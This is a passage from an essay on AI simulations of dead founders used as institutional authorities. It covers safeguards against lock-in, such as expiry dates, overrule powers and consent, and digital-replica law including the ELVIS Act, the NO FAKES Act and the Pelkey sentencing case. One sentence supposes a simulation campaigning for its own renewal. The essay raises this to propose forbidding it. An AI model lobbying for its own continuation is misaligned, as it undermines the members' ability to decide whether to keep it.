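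A simulation might also admit that the founder was wrong. Jefferson expected real founders to do so. In an 1816 letter, published as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to “Henry Tompkinson” (Samuel Kercheval)*, he mocked people who thought his generation's constitutions too sacred to touch. He wrote that forty years of experience in government were worth a century of reading, and that the men of that generation would say so themselves "were they to rise from the dead".

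An admission like this could free people who would never contradict the founder themselves to drop a doctrine. But if they drop it only because the simulation has, they are still deferring, and the next update could restore the doctrine. Whoever controls the simulation could also fake such an admission. Reformers would do better to use the simulation to find the founder's reasons and the facts the founder relied on, then argue in their own name.

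### Keeping a simulated authority open to revision

The argument for lock-in needs a simulation that gives faithful answers, powerful people who obey it, a past in which the founder's silence allowed change, and permanence. Institutions could adopt several safeguards, each of which weakens at least one of these premises:

| Safeguard | Premise it weakens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation only advises | Obedience | Leaders who ignore the advice have to explain why, so few do |
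| It expires on a fixed date | Permanence | Renewal becomes a formality |
| Members can read its sources and instructions | Obedience, when an answer has no basis in the record | Few people read them, and the underlying model's training stays secret |
| It says how uncertain each answer is | Faithful answers to open questions | The model misjudges its own certainty, or listeners ignore the warning |
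| Rival teams run their own versions | Obedience | All the versions use the same underlying model, or each faction hears only one |
| A living body can overrule it | Obedience, and the need for a silent founder | The body never dares to use its power |
| The founder must have consented | Faithful answers, since a founder who refuses leaves no simulation | The founders keenest to rule after death are the likeliest to agree |

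Safeguards that depend on listeners' attention are probably the weakest. Churchgoers applauded an AI Charlie Kirk even though their pastors had clearly labelled it as AI, and people chatted with a simulation as if it were the dead person even when it referred to that person in the third person. A percentage beside each of the simulated founder's answers may have no more effect.

An expiry date takes effect without anyone having to organize a repeal, which is the advantage Jefferson saw in it. If the simulation shuts down after, say, ten years unless two-thirds of the members vote to keep it, its supporters have to win the vote, rather than its critics. The period should be short enough that some voters remember how the institution managed without the simulation. The institution would also have to forbid the simulation from campaigning for its own renewal.

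A power to overrule the founder is of little use if nobody has practised using it. A board could discuss each question and record a provisional vote before consulting the simulation. Members would then know their own views, and comparing the provisional vote with the final one would show how often the simulation's answer changed the result. If the board almost always switched to that answer, it would be treating the simulation as binding, even if the simulation's role was officially advisory.

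Consent mainly protects the person whom the simulation represents. Nairn and Bhargava, in *The Datafication of the Soul*, mention a proposed "do not bot me" clause that would let people forbid simulations of themselves after death. The clause can't help founders who died before anyone thought of it. Where a founder has agreed to be simulated, followers may defer more readily, since they can say that the founder wanted to be asked. A founder would do more to prevent this deference by agreeing only to a simulation that expires and that the living can overrule.

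### What the law says about digital replicas

Current law deals mostly with who may copy a dead person's voice or face. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, makes a person's voice their property, including AI imitations of it. Afterlife AI's *ELVIS Act Explained* (2026), a guide by a company that sells AI personas, says the right lasts at least ten years after death and then for as long as the estate keeps using it. The estate of the singer Dolly Parton, who died in August 2026, may be the Act's first real test. For a simulated founder, this rule gives heirs who want to keep control of the voice a reason to keep using it indefinitely.

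California and Washington have their own digital replica laws, and one of California's specifically covers the dead (Blake, *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights*, 2026). There is no equivalent federal law, but the *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create a national right over digital replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in June (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes*, 2026). At the end of September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked what appears to be the same bill on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

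The bill defines a digital replica as a highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. It would seem to cover the Matsushita AI's voice and video but not a version that gave the same advice in writing, which could influence a company just as much. Nobody alive has heard Madison speak, so a law about voices would do little to restrain people who simulate him.

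Courts have begun to consider how much weight a simulation's words should carry. In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction of the man who killed Chris Pelkey but overturned his sentence. O’Grady (2026), in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports that the judges found a "fundamental error" in the trial court's decision to allow and rely on the AI video of Pelkey.

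Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, says she chose not to have the avatar forgive the killer because she did not know whether her brother would have. The avatar did say that he believed in forgiveness, and Worth later reported that Pelkey "forgave the man who killed him".
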